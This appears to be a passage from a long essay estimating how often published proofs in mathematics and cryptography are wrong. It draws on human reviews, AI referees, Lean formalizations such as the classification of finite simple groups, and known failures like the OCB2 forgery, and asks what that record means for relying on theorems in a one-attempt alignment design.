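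He plans to draw 100 papers at random and settle publicly whether each one's proofs are right. If they are, he will write versions that a proof assistant can check. If a proof is wrong, he will publish a counterexample to one of its steps. He wants to count the errors that careful readers miss, so reading the papers carefully would not be enough, and a longer write-up of a proof may repeat its mistake. If he finds a step he can neither prove nor refute, he will ask the authors. His estimate can tolerate about ten unresolved papers unless the true error rate is close to zero.

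A hundred papers are enough to reject at least one of the hypotheses. If only 1% of papers were flawed, the chance of finding 28 or more flawed ones in a random sample of 84 would be about one in 10³⁴. If more than half were flawed, the chance of drawing 100 correct papers in a row would be less than one in 10³⁰. Confirming the first hypothesis takes a larger sample than rejecting the second. Even if 2% of papers were flawed, a sample of 100 would contain no flawed ones about 13% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, Bernstein would need a sample of 299 papers with no flawed ones.

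He samples only from 2024 preprints on algorithms for attacking cryptographic systems, refereed or not, from the server of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, because he knows the subject. He picks papers using a random-number generator with a fixed starting point, so anyone can reproduce the order, and skips those by his recent co-authors. From experience, he expects a computer-checked proof to take him a few weeks at first and perhaps less than a week later, and he hopes to find each counterexample in under a day.

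Bernstein counts a paper as wrong if a proof in it contains even one false claim, however easy the error is to fix. His rate will therefore be higher than one based on Lamport's "serious" errors. He uses this strict rule because deciding which errors are serious is subjective, and because some theorems that are easy to fix cause disasters if people use them before anyone has fixed them. The second reason is especially relevant to a design that gets one attempt.

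The first paper in his sample, by Cavicchioni, Meneghetti and Tognolini, analyses information-set decoding, a family of algorithms for attacking certain codes. Given a matrix H and a vector s, the algorithm looks for a vector e that satisfies He = s and has few nonzero entries. It picks a group of positions called an information set, guesses that exactly v of the nonzero entries are in it, and keeps trying until it finds a solution. A corollary in the paper gives a finite formula for the average running time.

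Bernstein found inputs on which the algorithm never stops. In a four-bit example of his construction, H keeps the first two bits of e and drops the last two, and s is (1, 0). At most one bit of e may be nonzero, and v is 1. The only solution is (1, 0, 0, 0). With this H, the only information set is the last two positions, and the algorithm requires one nonzero bit there, so it rejects the solution and searches forever. Any average running time that includes this input is infinite, so the formula is wrong.

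This took Bernstein less than a day. The error probably does little practical harm. Almost all large matrices have many information sets, and in small experiments the algorithm has not behaved differently on the matrices that cryptographers use. A 1988 paper on the same algorithm claimed no theorem about it, and a 1989 paper on an improved version said that its theorems were about a simplified model. The 2024 paper claimed to have proven what others had treated as a good estimate.

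Even one paper is some evidence. If fewer than 1% of the papers in this pool contained a false claim, the first paper drawn would have had less than a 1% chance of containing one. But a rate of 20% would also explain the result quite well, so this draw gives little support to the claim that more than half are flawed. Bernstein's paper leaves the other 99 unchecked.

### Rivin's AI referee

AI systems can read far more papers than Bergman could. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) ran an automated referee, which he developed with GPT-5 and Claude, on tens of thousands of papers from the preprint server arXiv. The system writes its own proof, compares it with the paper's, and gives a verdict such as "paper wrong, model correct", "paper incomplete" or "both wrong". Rivin reports errors in 11.4% of 20,666 papers on dynamical systems, 9.6% of 23,761 on numerical analysis and 6.1% of 3,720 on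 category theory.

These are rates of flags, and Rivin doesn't say how often the flags are right. He writes that he began with mathematics because as a mathematician he "could better validate the system's outputs", but he describes no systematic check by people.

His examples raise doubts about the system's reliability. He lists seven papers by Euler as containing errors. The verdict on four is "both wrong", meaning that the system's own proof also failed, and on a fifth it is "paper incomplete". In one of the four, Euler discusses when an infinite sum of powers of x has a finite expression. The system offers a counterexample with the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on. The series does sum to (1 + x)/(1 − x³), but the system describes the exponents as having "unbounded gaps", when every gap is 1 or 2. The reason given for flagging Euler's claim is therefore wrong, although the claim itself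 may still be wrong. The texts are also modern translations, so some of the errors could be the translators'.

The totals don't agree either. The abstract gives over 37,000 papers, the conclusion over 65,000, and the main table adds up to 48,996. Rivin's first version, ten days earlier, listed 862 errors in 13,209 papers on geometric topology, a rate of 6.5%. The revised version lists 16 in 446, or 3.6%, and describes those papers as a partial sample. For category theory, the rate went from 0% of 93 papers to 6.1% of 3,720, but parts of the revised text still discuss the 0% figure. These discrepancies don't show that the flags are wrong, but the figures need more checking before anyone relies on them.

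Without knowing how accurate the system is, nobody can turn its flags into an error rate. The relation is:

share flagged = (share flawed) × (chance of catching a flaw) + (share sound) × (chance of a false alarm)

The system flagged 10% of the papers in Rivin's main table. If it never raises a false alarm but catches only one flawed paper in five, half of the papers are flawed. If it catches half of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, about 11% are flawed. If it wrongly flags 10% of sound papers, there may be no flawed papers. Rivin's figures are therefore compatible with both of Bernstein's hypotheses.

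### Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*

In December 2026 Google DeepMind released a collection of mathematics and computer science papers that AI, mainly its model Gemini 4, had rewritten in Lean. This kind of audit has an advantage over Rivin's because Lean can check any disproof Gemini produces. A false alarm is therefore unlikely to come from bad logic, though it can still come from a bad translation into Lean.

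Noles's *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code* reports that 1,109 of 27,939 papers, or 4.0%, have a section headed "Refuted Key Results". The share is 2.1% for mathematics and 5.9% for computer science. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) gives the same total, citing a survey by Vibe Math Lab on 5 December. On the Czech site Root.cz, miho's *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku* gives a smaller total, 25,031, but also a share of about 4%. Dividing 1,109 by the "about 24,000" papers in DoNews' *谷歌用AI形式化验证2.4万篇数学论文，1109篇关键结论被证伪* (2026) gives 4.6%, but 4.0% is the better figure; the DoNews brief carries a notice saying an AI model wrote it.

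The meaning of "refuted" is less clear. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), explains that when Gemini could not prove a statement it had translated, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and had Lean check it. Statements with a counterexample that passed were listed as "refuted". According to the website of Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, Lean accepts every file, and none contains "sorry", the keyword that stands in for a missing proof. But the match between each formal statement and the original, and the remarks about the papers, "remain experimental and require human verification". Entries carry the labels "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", the latter meaning that nobody had yet asked the paper's authors.

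The mark means that an AI system wrote its own version of a paper's main result and then disproved that version, so the result in the paper may still be true. Radar Digital lists other possible causes that the project itself gives: an unstated assumption, a convention that Gemini didn't follow, or a mistranslation. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) illustrates mistranslation with other Lean code. miho adds that Gemini may have worked from an old version of a paper. None of these reports divides the 1,109 into false theorems, mistranslations and printing slips. DoNews says the main cause is formal statements that depart from the originals, but it gives no count.

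The individual cases vary in severity. According to 新智元, several theorems in a paper on Bayesian learning assumed that a loss function reaches its minimum. Some loss functions don't; e⁻ˣ, for example, gets arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it. Gemini added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems. If the paper did omit this condition, its theorems were false as printed but easy to repair. In a paper on quantum computing, Gemini noted four discrepancies and wrote that correcting them leaves the algorithm and the resources it needs unchanged, so they count as slips under the previous section's grades.

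miho describes two more serious cases, both in work that referees had accepted. One is a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics*. It says that certain averages approach 1, but in Gemini's counterexample their real part stays at one half. The disputed claim is also in the journal's version, so Gemini had not simply read an old draft. It proposed a repair for this claim, but it reported other problems in the paper that it couldn't repair. The other is a paper from ICALP 2026, a computer science conference. Its authors add a rule to a proof system to make the system more powerful. Gemini's report objects that the new rule already follows from the old ones, in which case adding it changes nothing. The objection affects three claims, and the report offers no repair. Experts still have to decide whether Gemini is right about either paper.

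A refutation can also be spurious because of the axioms it relies on. Lean's library lacks many known theorems, so the project adds some of them as axioms, called megatheorems, which Lean accepts without proof. If Gemini stated one of them wrongly, so that it contradicts the rest of mathematics, Lean would accept a proof of any statement from it, including the "refutation" of a true theorem. Radar Digital notes that the project records which papers depend on megatheorems, so reviewers could start with the refutations that don't use them.

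The mark can also miss errors. If a theorem is true but its published proof is flawed, Gemini may find another proof, and Lean will accept it. Kempe's flawed paper on the four-colour theorem, for instance, might not be marked, because the theorem is true. The 1,109 are candidates for false statements, and the number of flawed proofs could be much larger. According to miho, 75% of the papers have lesser remarks, but these include differences of wording, so 75% is not a rate of flawed proofs either.

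Unflagged papers could also contain false theorems, if Gemini's version of a theorem was true but weaker than the original. If just 5% of the 26,830 unflagged papers had a false key result, that would be 1,342 papers, more than all the flagged ones. Mathematicians could estimate the share of correct flags to within about ten percentage points by judging 100 flagged papers drawn at random. But they would also have to check a sample of the unflagged papers, which is much more work because there is no counterexample to start from.

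### How the counts compare

Bergman found false results in 13% of the papers he reviewed, while Gemini marked a key result as refuted in 2.1% of mathematics papers. These counts may not conflict, because Lamport counted any false result and Gemini marked only key results. Gemini may also have missed many false results, or the papers Bergman reviewed may have been worse than average. If half of Gemini's mathematics flags are right and it missed nothing, about 1% of the papers have a false key result. The top of Lamport's interval is 22%. For a mathematics paper that nobody has singled out for extra checking, any estimate between 1% and 22% is defensible on this evidence, and the middle of the range is more plausible than either end.

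| Pool | Method | What the count includes | Rate | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 papers, mostly on ring theory (Lamport) | One careful reviewer | Flawed proofs and false results | 33% (24–44%) | Low for these papers, since Bergman could miss errors; unknown for other fields |
| The same 84 papers | The same | False results only | 13% (7.5–22%) | The same |
| Mathematics journals (Grcar, as Bernstein reports) | Count of printed corrections | Papers with an erratum | Well under 1% | Very low, since most flaws may never lead to an erratum |
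| 722 AI-written papers from OpenAI | Count of retractions after about a month | Papers retracted for a sign error | 0.4% | Low, since readers had little time |
| 2024 preprints on attacking cryptographic systems (Bernstein) | Computer-checked proof or public counterexample | Papers with any false claim in a proof | 1 of the first 1; 99 to go | Little bias for this pool, but far too few papers so far |
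| arXiv papers in five categories (Rivin) | AI referee | Papers that the system flagged | 3.6–13.6% by category | Unknown: false alarms raise it, missed errors lower it |
| Mathematics papers in *Formal Papers* (Noles) | AI translation into Lean | Papers with a key result marked "refuted" | 2.1% | Unknown: mistranslations raise it, missed errors lower it |
| Computer science papers in *Formal Papers* (Noles) | The same | The same | 5.9% | The same |

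## Checking the results that others build on

Few people needed most of the papers in those counts. An alignment design would more likely rest on results that many people know, teach and build on, which should contain fewer errors because more people have read them. This seems to hold for the conclusions of famous theorems, with some spectacular exceptions, but it holds less well for their published proofs.

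### Foundations that proved inconsistent

A system of axioms is inconsistent if some statement P and its negation both follow from it. Every other statement Q then follows too, because P implies "P or Q", and "P or Q" together with not-P implies Q. A proof in such a system can be valid at every step and still establish nothing, so a referee who only checks the steps won't find the problem.

In the 1890s Gottlob Frege set out to derive arithmetic from logic alone. He treated the extension of a concept (roughly, the collection of things it applies to) as an object. Under his Basic Law V, two concepts have the same extension exactly when they apply to the same things. In June 1902, when Frege's second volume was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in the system.

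Russell's argument starts with a concept R, which applies to an object x when x is the extension of some concept that does not apply to x. For example, R applies to the extension of "planet", because the collection of all planets is not a planet. Let r be the extension of R.

- Suppose R applies to r. Then r is the extension of some concept F that does not apply to r. Since r is also the extension of R, Basic Law V implies that F and R apply to the same things. F does not apply to r, so R doesn't either, which contradicts the supposition.
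- So R does not apply to r. But then r is the extension of a concept, namely R, that does not apply to r. That is the condition for R to apply to r, so R does apply to it.

Frege added an appendix with a weaker law, but logicians later showed that this law also fails, because it implies that there is at most one object. His logic of "for all" and "there is" held up, and so did most of his arithmetic. He had needed Basic Law V mainly to show that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs can be paired off with the Gs. In the 1980s philosophers pointed out that the rest of his arithmetic follows from this pairing principle, which nobody has found to be inconsistent.

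Alonzo Church published a logic based on functions in 1932, partly to avoid Russell's paradox. Two of his students, Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, derived a contradiction from it in 1935. Church kept the part that describes how to apply a function to an input, which is the lambda calculus. He and Rosser proved it consistent in 1936, and computer scientists still use it as a model of programming. The system in Willard Quine's 1940 book *Mathematical Logic* let too many classes be members of other classes, and Rosser found a contradiction in it too. Quine adopted a stricter axiom proposed by Hao Wang and kept most of the rest of the book.

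Per Martin-Löf's type theory of 1971 had a type of all types, which contained itself. Jean-Yves Girard showed in 1972 that this leads to a contradiction. Martin-Löf kept the rest of the theory and replaced the type of all types with an infinite series of universes, each belonging to the next. Lean and Rocq, which now check other people's proofs, use a similar series, and their logic descends from Martin-Löf's inconsistent theory.

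We can't calculate a failure rate from these four failures because nobody has counted how many foundations logicians proposed. The set theory that most mathematicians use goes back to Ernst Zermelo's axioms of 1908, and nobody has found a contradiction in it. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so mathematicians trust this set theory partly because it has lasted. The four failures did little damage to mathematics because few people had started to work in the systems and each author could keep the part that was sound.

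Many more people relied on the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which flourished from the 1880s to the 1930s. Fukui describes its theorems as deep but its foundations as unsound, with some claims that were false. One false claim came from Francesco Severi, who grouped finite collections of points on a surface into equivalence classes and assumed that finitely many parameters could describe those classes. David Mumford showed that no finite number is enough for a large class of surfaces. Other mathematicians had to prove the school's celebrated, refereed work again from the ground up.

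Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, also found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong, and that another of his well-known papers contained a false claim. According to Fukui, Voevodsky's explanation was that nobody checks a hard technical argument in detail when they trust its author.

### Famous theorems in a proof assistant

Famous theorems provide a better test than anecdotes because several have had every step checked. Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, with help from Benjamin Werner. He then led a team that formalized the odd order theorem, which Walter Feit and John Thompson had proved in 1963. It states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning that one can build it up from commutative pieces. Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* reports that the formalization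 took more than six years.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. After several years, a panel of twelve referees was 99% certain that it was right but could not certify all of it. Hales started a formal proof in 2003 and completed it with many collaborators in 2014. He and some of those collaborators published a list of errata for the original proof in 2010.

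None of these three projects overturned its theorem. *Errors discovered as a result of formalization* (Paulson, 2020) quotes a message from Timothy Chow, who recalls that when people looked in 2014 for a significant error that formalization had exposed, there seemed to be none. By 2020 there were some. Paulson adds an error that his own group found in a paper on quantum games cited nearly a thousand times.

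A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September 2026. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a model from Anthropic formalized a 1995 exposition of the proof by Wiles and Taylor. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare selected parts of the Lean code with the papers behind them. None of the differences he investigated established an error in the literature. This is limited evidence that the literature is correct, because he also found that the code proves some results only for the particular curves that the argument needs. If a published lemma were false in general but true for those curves, the formal proof would still succeed and the error could go unnoticed.

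Kevin Buzzard's team ran into a false lemma while formalizing a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The team needed divided powers, which behave like xⁿ/n! in number systems where one cannot divide by n!. Bernstein notes that the proof of Lemma 8 in a 1976 paper by Norbert Roby contains an error, and that the lemma itself "seems to be false". An appendix on the same subject in a 1978 book by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus also contains errors. Antoine Chambert-Loir came across the problem while translating the material into Lean, according to a news summary that Wheeler posted to a mailing list on formal proof, and mathematicians soon repaired it.

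| Theorem | Formal proof | Size and effort | Effect on the published proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 2005, Rocq | One main author, with help | No significant error known |
| Odd order theorem | 2012, Rocq | About 150,000 lines with libraries; six years | No significant error known |
| Kepler conjecture | 2014, HOL Light and Isabelle | About 500,000 lines; about 20 work-years | Errata published along the way |
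| Fermat's Last Theorem | September 2026, Lean | Written by an AI model | No error found in the parts audited |
| Classification of finite simple groups | October 2026, Lean | 43.1 million lines; 24 days | 34 noteworthy deviations |

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of reversible transformations that one can carry out one after another, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers factor into primes. The classification lists every finite simple group. Each is a cyclic group of prime order, an alternating group (the even permutations of at least five objects), a group of Lie type (from one of sixteen infinite families), or one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

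Much of the difficulty in classifying the finite simple groups lies in proving that the list is complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Most of the papers appeared between 1955 and 1983, according to Solomon's *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (1995).

Omissions were a real danger. In a long series of papers, John Thompson classified the groups that satisfy a certain condition on their subgroups. Thompson (1974) admits in *Nonsolvable finite groups all of whose local subgroups are solvable, VI* that earlier work had missed a group, and he adds its simple subgroup, which has 17,971,200 elements, to the list in his main theorem. The earlier list was wrong as printed, but the correction required no other change to the earlier papers.

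Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the whole classification was complete, but nobody had published a proof for the quasithin groups (roughly, those with a small structure around the prime 2). Geoffrey Mason had written a long but unfinished manuscript on them. Saunders Mac Lane remarked in 1994 that part of the classification was still unpublished, as Fukui notes. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled the quasithin case in 2004 with a 1,221-page proof. The classification was still incomplete then, because everyone had overlooked another case, which Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later repaired. In the meantime other mathematicians used the classification freely, although it was an open statement by the grades used earlier.

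In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formal proof in Lean of the classification of finite simple groups. Dozens of AI agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, wrote its 43.1 million lines. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe it in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* as following the original, first-generation proof. The Xena Project warns that AI-written Lean code needs tests before anyone relies on it, but the theorem is true if the formal statement is the intended one.

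The agents found many problems in the published arguments. Axiom describes most as minor (misprints, wrong table entries, dropped hypotheses) but counts 34 as noteworthy deviations that somebody had to resolve. Самойлова (2026), in *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*, reports that the 34 include statements with counterexamples. Bernstein credits Axiom with counterexamples to more than 30 published claims. If he is right, most of the 34 are false statements, not just steps that needed more explanation.

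### The flaw in the Unbalanced Group Theorem

Axiom considers a problem with the Unbalanced Group Theorem the most substantial. Group theorists often study a simple group through its involutions, which are elements of order 2, such as a swap. The centralizer of an involution t consists of the elements that commute with t, meaning that applying them before or after t gives the same result. Group theorists try to reconstruct the whole group from these centralizers, but stray pieces with an odd number of elements get in the way.

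In *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, Cook (2026) defines unbalanced groups using O(G), the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements. (A normal subgroup is, roughly, one by which the group can be divided.) G is unbalanced if it has an involution t, with centralizer C(t), such that O(C(t)) does not lie inside O(G).

The group G of the 2,520 even permutations of seven objects is unbalanced. Let t swap 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Cycling 5, 6 and 7 doesn't move those four objects, so it commutes with t. The three permutations that cycle 5, 6 and 7 (counting the one that leaves them alone) form O(C(t)). But G is simple, so its only normal subgroups are itself and the identity, and O(G) contains only the identity. O(C(t)) is therefore not contained in O(G).

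By the theorem, every such imbalance comes from one of a few sources. Gilman and Solomon stated the theorem when it was still a conjecture, and they listed the sources as groups of Lie type over fields of odd order, alternating groups of odd degree like the one above, and two individual groups. If the list were incomplete, any argument in the classification that used it to rule out a new simple group could have been wrong.

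In 1986, John Walter published the proof that Axiom later followed. The most detailed account of its flaw is in 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Walter claimed that applying a certain operation to any group in a certain family gives another group in that family. This is like claiming that half of an even number is always even, which is true for 4, 8 and 12 but false for 6. Walter's claim fails for PSL₂(49), a group made from 2 × 2 matrices over a number system with 49 elements. The operation turns it into a group that is excluded from the family because 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime one less than a power of two.

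The excluded group is presumably PSL₂(7), which is contained in PSL₂(49) because the 49-element number system contains one with 7 elements. The two groups differ in the centralizer of an involution. In PSL₂(49) it has 48 elements, and its largest normal subgroup of odd size has 3 elements. In PSL₂(7) it has 8 elements, so its only subgroup of odd size is the identity. A reader who tested the assertion on ordinary larger primes could easily have missed the exception.

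Axiom could have switched to the second-generation proof, a later rewriting of the classification, but that would have required formalizing a lot of new material. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original proof, and they suggested another route based on ideas Solomon published in 1976. Axiom's system then proved a new result, "Preservation of simple tops", and used it to derive the form of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification needs.

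As with Kempe's proof, the argument was flawed but the theorem was true, so only someone who had reused Walter's assertion would have to start again.

### What FormaTheoria found in the same subject

A group centred on Tsinghua University separately formalized part of the same mathematics, up to the Bender–Suzuki theorem. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *FORMATHEORIA* that their AI-assisted system used 1,037 pages from 15 books and papers to produce more than 994,000 lines of Lean in about seven months. They also formalized the odd order theorem, which now has formal proofs by different teams in different proof assistants.

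The most serious error they found was in the statement of Dickson's theorem in Bertram Huppert's standard textbook on finite groups. The theorem lists the possible subgroups of PSL₂(pᶠ), where p is prime. One entry covers groups built from a subgroup with pᵐ elements and a cyclic subgroup with t elements. As printed, t must divide both (pᵐ − 1)/d and pᶠ − 1, where d is 2 for odd p. The correct condition is that t must divide both pᵐ − 1 and (pᶠ − 1)/d.

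The two sets of conditions give different results when p = 3, f = 2 and m = 1. The printed conditions require t to divide both 1 and 8, so t can only be 1. The correct conditions require t to divide both 2 and 4, so t can also be 2. PSL₂(9) has the same structure as the group of even permutations of six objects, which contains a subgroup with t = 2. This subgroup has six elements, obtained by combining the permutation that cycles 1, 2 and 3 with the one that swaps 1 with 2 and 4 with 5. The printed list omits it.

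The other defects are smaller:

- The definition of one type of subgroup has an M where it should have an H, both in the book by Helmut Bender and George Glauberman and in Thomas Peterfalvi's. The system failed repeatedly to prove a proposition from this definition, until a person read the book's proof and saw what the definition should have been.
- A lemma of Peterfalvi's holds only if a certain group has an odd number of elements, which he does not state. He already knows this wherever he uses the lemma.
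- Graham Higman's proof of a lemma lists one basis element too many.

Nie and colleagues also found two cases where authors define the same term differently. In the first, the definitions are equivalent. In the second, one definition implies the other, which is all the proof needs. Someone reading either book alone would see nothing wrong.

The four defects amount to about one per 260 pages, but two of them, a misprint and an index slip, would be minor by Axiom's standard. The defects in Dickson's theorem and perhaps Peterfalvi's lemma would count as noteworthy. That makes one or two in 1,037 pages, roughly in line with the 2.4 expected at Axiom's rate. The comparison is loose because Nie and colleagues describe their list as representative and may have missed some defects. The system repaired most defects without reporting them separately, and its logs were searched only later. They also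 worked largely from textbooks and later expositions, which should contain fewer errors than the original papers.

### From defects to a true conclusion

Axiom's 34 noteworthy deviations in 15,000 pages come to about one per 440 pages. If they fall at random, an average article in the original proof, which is about 30 pages long, has a 6.6% chance of containing at least one. That is half the share of papers with false results in Bergman's reviews. The chance that the whole proof contains none is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so noteworthy errors were practically certain in a proof of this length, but its conclusion was still true.

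The rate could easily be too low. Cureton and colleagues list 715 papers and books, but the plan they first gave the agents drew on 139. If the agents worked through only 5,000 of the 15,000 pages, the rate is one per 147 pages. An agent that proved a lemma its own way might also have missed a flaw in the published proof.

The 34 deviations are closer to one test of whether errors make a theorem false than to 34, because they all bear on the same conclusion. If the classification is true, none of them could have made it false. No failures in 34 independent trials would let one say with 95% confidence that fewer than 8.4% of such errors are fatal, but one success is very little evidence about the next theorem.

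Its special circumstances may explain more. One may be redundancy, since group theorists had several ways to reach many of the same results. The repair of Walter's proof supports this, because Solomon's ideas were already ten years old when Walter published. Mathematicians were also rewriting the entire proof (Thomas, 2015, *Rewriting the enormous theorem*), which gave them a reason to go over the old arguments. The quasithin case is evidence against redundancy, because it had no complete proof for two decades and supplying one took 1,221 pages.

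Knowledge of examples probably helped more. Researchers searched for simple groups for over a century. They found five sporadic ones by the 1870s, another in 1965, many more by the mid-1970s, and none since. If the classification were false, there would have to be another simple group that nobody had found. Known examples can also expose an incomplete list. Thompson's list left out a group, and anyone who knew that group could find the error by checking the list for it. But this check only catches omissions of groups that are already known.

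Mathematicians most readily cite heavy use as a reason to trust a result. When Roby's lemma failed, Buzzard was sure that somebody could rescue crystalline cohomology, which depended on it, because people had used the theory so much since the 1970s that a real problem would have come to light. He was right. But four decades of use did not expose the error in Roos's theorem, whose exceptions lay outside the familiar categories. Use might also fail to expose an omission from the classification of finite simple groups. A typical application checks that every group on the list has some property, and if a missing group also had that property, the application would still give the right answer.

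A new theory about AI systems would have little of this protection. It would have few examples, and probably only one line of argument for each main theorem and a handful of users. Asking separate teams to prove the same result in different ways could add some redundancy, but the theory would still lack fifty years of use before the first attempt.

### Which theorems people choose to formalize

All five famous theorems in the table turned out to be true. Even if they were a random sample of important theorems, as many as 45% of such theorems could still be false (again with 95% confidence). And the sample is far from random, because a project that takes six years, or twenty work-years, needs people who are already convinced that the theorem is true.

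The table also has a more basic bias. It lists formalized theorems, which must all be true because a sound proof assistant cannot accept a proof of a false statement unless its axioms are inconsistent. An attempt to formalize a false theorem can end only in a correction or an abandoned project, like Fukui's attempt with the magic square. Estimating how often important theorems are false would require listing formalization attempts when they begin and following all of them.

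The results that famous theorems depend on are less carefully selected. People gave FormaTheoria three books, and the system found the other twelve sources by following citations to results it needed. Those twelve supplied 680 of the 1,037 pages, including the false version of Dickson's theorem. Chambert-Loir came to Roby's lemma in a similar way, because a more famous proof depended on it. Nobody had chosen either result for its reliability, and in both cases the statement itself needed correcting, but the larger theory survived.

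If a one-attempt design needs only the conclusion of a famous theorem, the record is reassuring, though too small and selective to give an error rate. But when the design uses a supporting result exactly as printed in the literature, the larger theorem's fame is much weaker evidence that the result is correct. A program that used Huppert's list to rule out subgroups would have made an error on the even permutations of six objects, even though the classification of finite simple groups is true.

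## Counting errors in computer science and cryptography

Cryptographers and computer scientists prove theorems about systems that people then build, so their record is a closer comparison for an alignment design than group theory's. Nobody has measured how often their proofs are flawed. Google DeepMind's audit marked key results as refuted more often in computer science than in mathematics, but those marks are still unverified. The best evidence is well-documented failures, including some in schemes that had become international standards.

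### Security proofs as reductions

For almost all practical encryption schemes, nobody can prove security outright, because nobody knows how to prove that the relevant computations are hard for every possible program. Cryptographers instead write a reduction, which shows how to turn any program that breaks the scheme into one that solves a problem experts believe is hard. If the problem really is hard, no efficient attack exists.

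Michael Rabin gave a simple example in 1979, when he showed that anyone who can take square roots modulo n, the product of two large secret primes, can also factor n. To do so, they choose a number x and give the root-finding program only the remainder of x² on division by n. That remainder has four square roots modulo n, and the program's output cannot depend on which one was x. Half the time it returns a root y other than x and −x, and then the greatest common divisor of x − y and n is a prime factor of n. With n = 77 and x = 10, the remainder is 23 and its roots are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the program returns 45, the difference is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77.

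Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide a security proof into four parts: a description of the scheme, a definition of the attacker's powers and goal, assumptions about which problems are hard to solve, and the reasoning that connects them. That reasoning was wrong for the three schemes below, OCB2, OAEP and XCB.

### The case that the OCB2 proof missed

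OCB2 is an authenticated encryption scheme, meaning it encrypts a message and attaches a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof, and it became part of an ISO standard in 2009. In 2018 Inoue and Minematsu showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker who gets the sender to encrypt one suitable message can always forge another.

Rogaway built OCB2 from a block cipher, E, which scrambles 128 bits at a time under a secret key. Each message has a nonce N, a number that the sender uses only once. The sender computes a secret value L = E(N) and derives masks 2L, 4L and so on from it. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ, and the multiplication follows the rules of a finite field in which 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. Let "len" be the block that encodes the number 128, the length of a full block. For a message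 of two full blocks, M₁ and M₂, the sender computes:

```
C₁  = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M₁)
Pad = E(4L ⊕ len)
C₂  = M₂ ⊕ Pad
Tag = E(12L ⊕ M₁ ⊕ M₂)
```

For a message of one full block, M, the computation is shorter:

```
Pad = E(2L ⊕ len)
C   = M ⊕ Pad
Tag = E(6L ⊕ M)
```

The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a two-block message in which M₁ is len and M₂ is any block the attacker knows. C₁ is then 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ len), where E(2L ⊕ len) is the pad for a one-block message with the same nonce. The attacker sends the receiver the one-block ciphertext C₁ ⊕ len with the same nonce and the tag M₂ ⊕ C₂.

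The receiver removes the one-block pad, E(2L ⊕ len). This cancels the same term inside C₁ and leaves the message 2L ⊕ len. The correct tag for that message is E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ len), which equals E(4L ⊕ len) because 6L ⊕ 2L = 4L. This value is also the pad from the two-block message, which the attacker already knows from M₂ ⊕ C₂, so the tags always match, however strong the block cipher is.

Rogaway had used the block cipher in two ways, masking both its input and its output for every block except the last, and only its input for the last block and the tag. He proved that the combination behaves like an ideal cipher, provided that nobody uses the same mask in both ways. A sender never does, because nonces do not repeat, but a receiver checking a forgery may have to. In a two-block message, the mask 2L is applied to both the input and the output of the cipher, while in a one-block message it is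 applied only to the input, so a forgery that is shorter than the original breaks the condition. Rogaway did not account for this in his proof that forgery is infeasible.

The claimed theorem put the chance of a forgery below 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for someone who had encrypted 2⁴⁰ blocks, or about 17 terabytes, with full-length tags, but the actual chance was 1 after two blocks. Masking the output of the last block's pad as well stops the attack and takes one more XOR. Inoue and Minematsu sketch a proof that the repaired scheme achieves the security Rogaway had claimed.

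The researchers who discovered the flaw had been rereading the proof for educational purposes. They believed OCB2 was secure and tried several times to fix the gap in the proof before they found an attack. Less than three weeks later, other researchers could recover whole messages. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combines these attacks and reports that OCB2 was being removed from the ISO standards. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", although he noted that Rogaway had been recommending a newer version, OCB3, for years. The attacks do not work on OCB3.

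### OAEP, secure by accident

In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, which mixes a message with random bits before a one-way function, usually RSA, encrypts the result. RSA-OAEP became the industry standard for RSA encryption, and MasterCard and Visa included it in an electronic payment standard. Cryptographers believed that Bellare and Rogaway had proved OAEP secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which an attacker trying to read one ciphertext can have any other ciphertext decrypted, including altered versions of the target.

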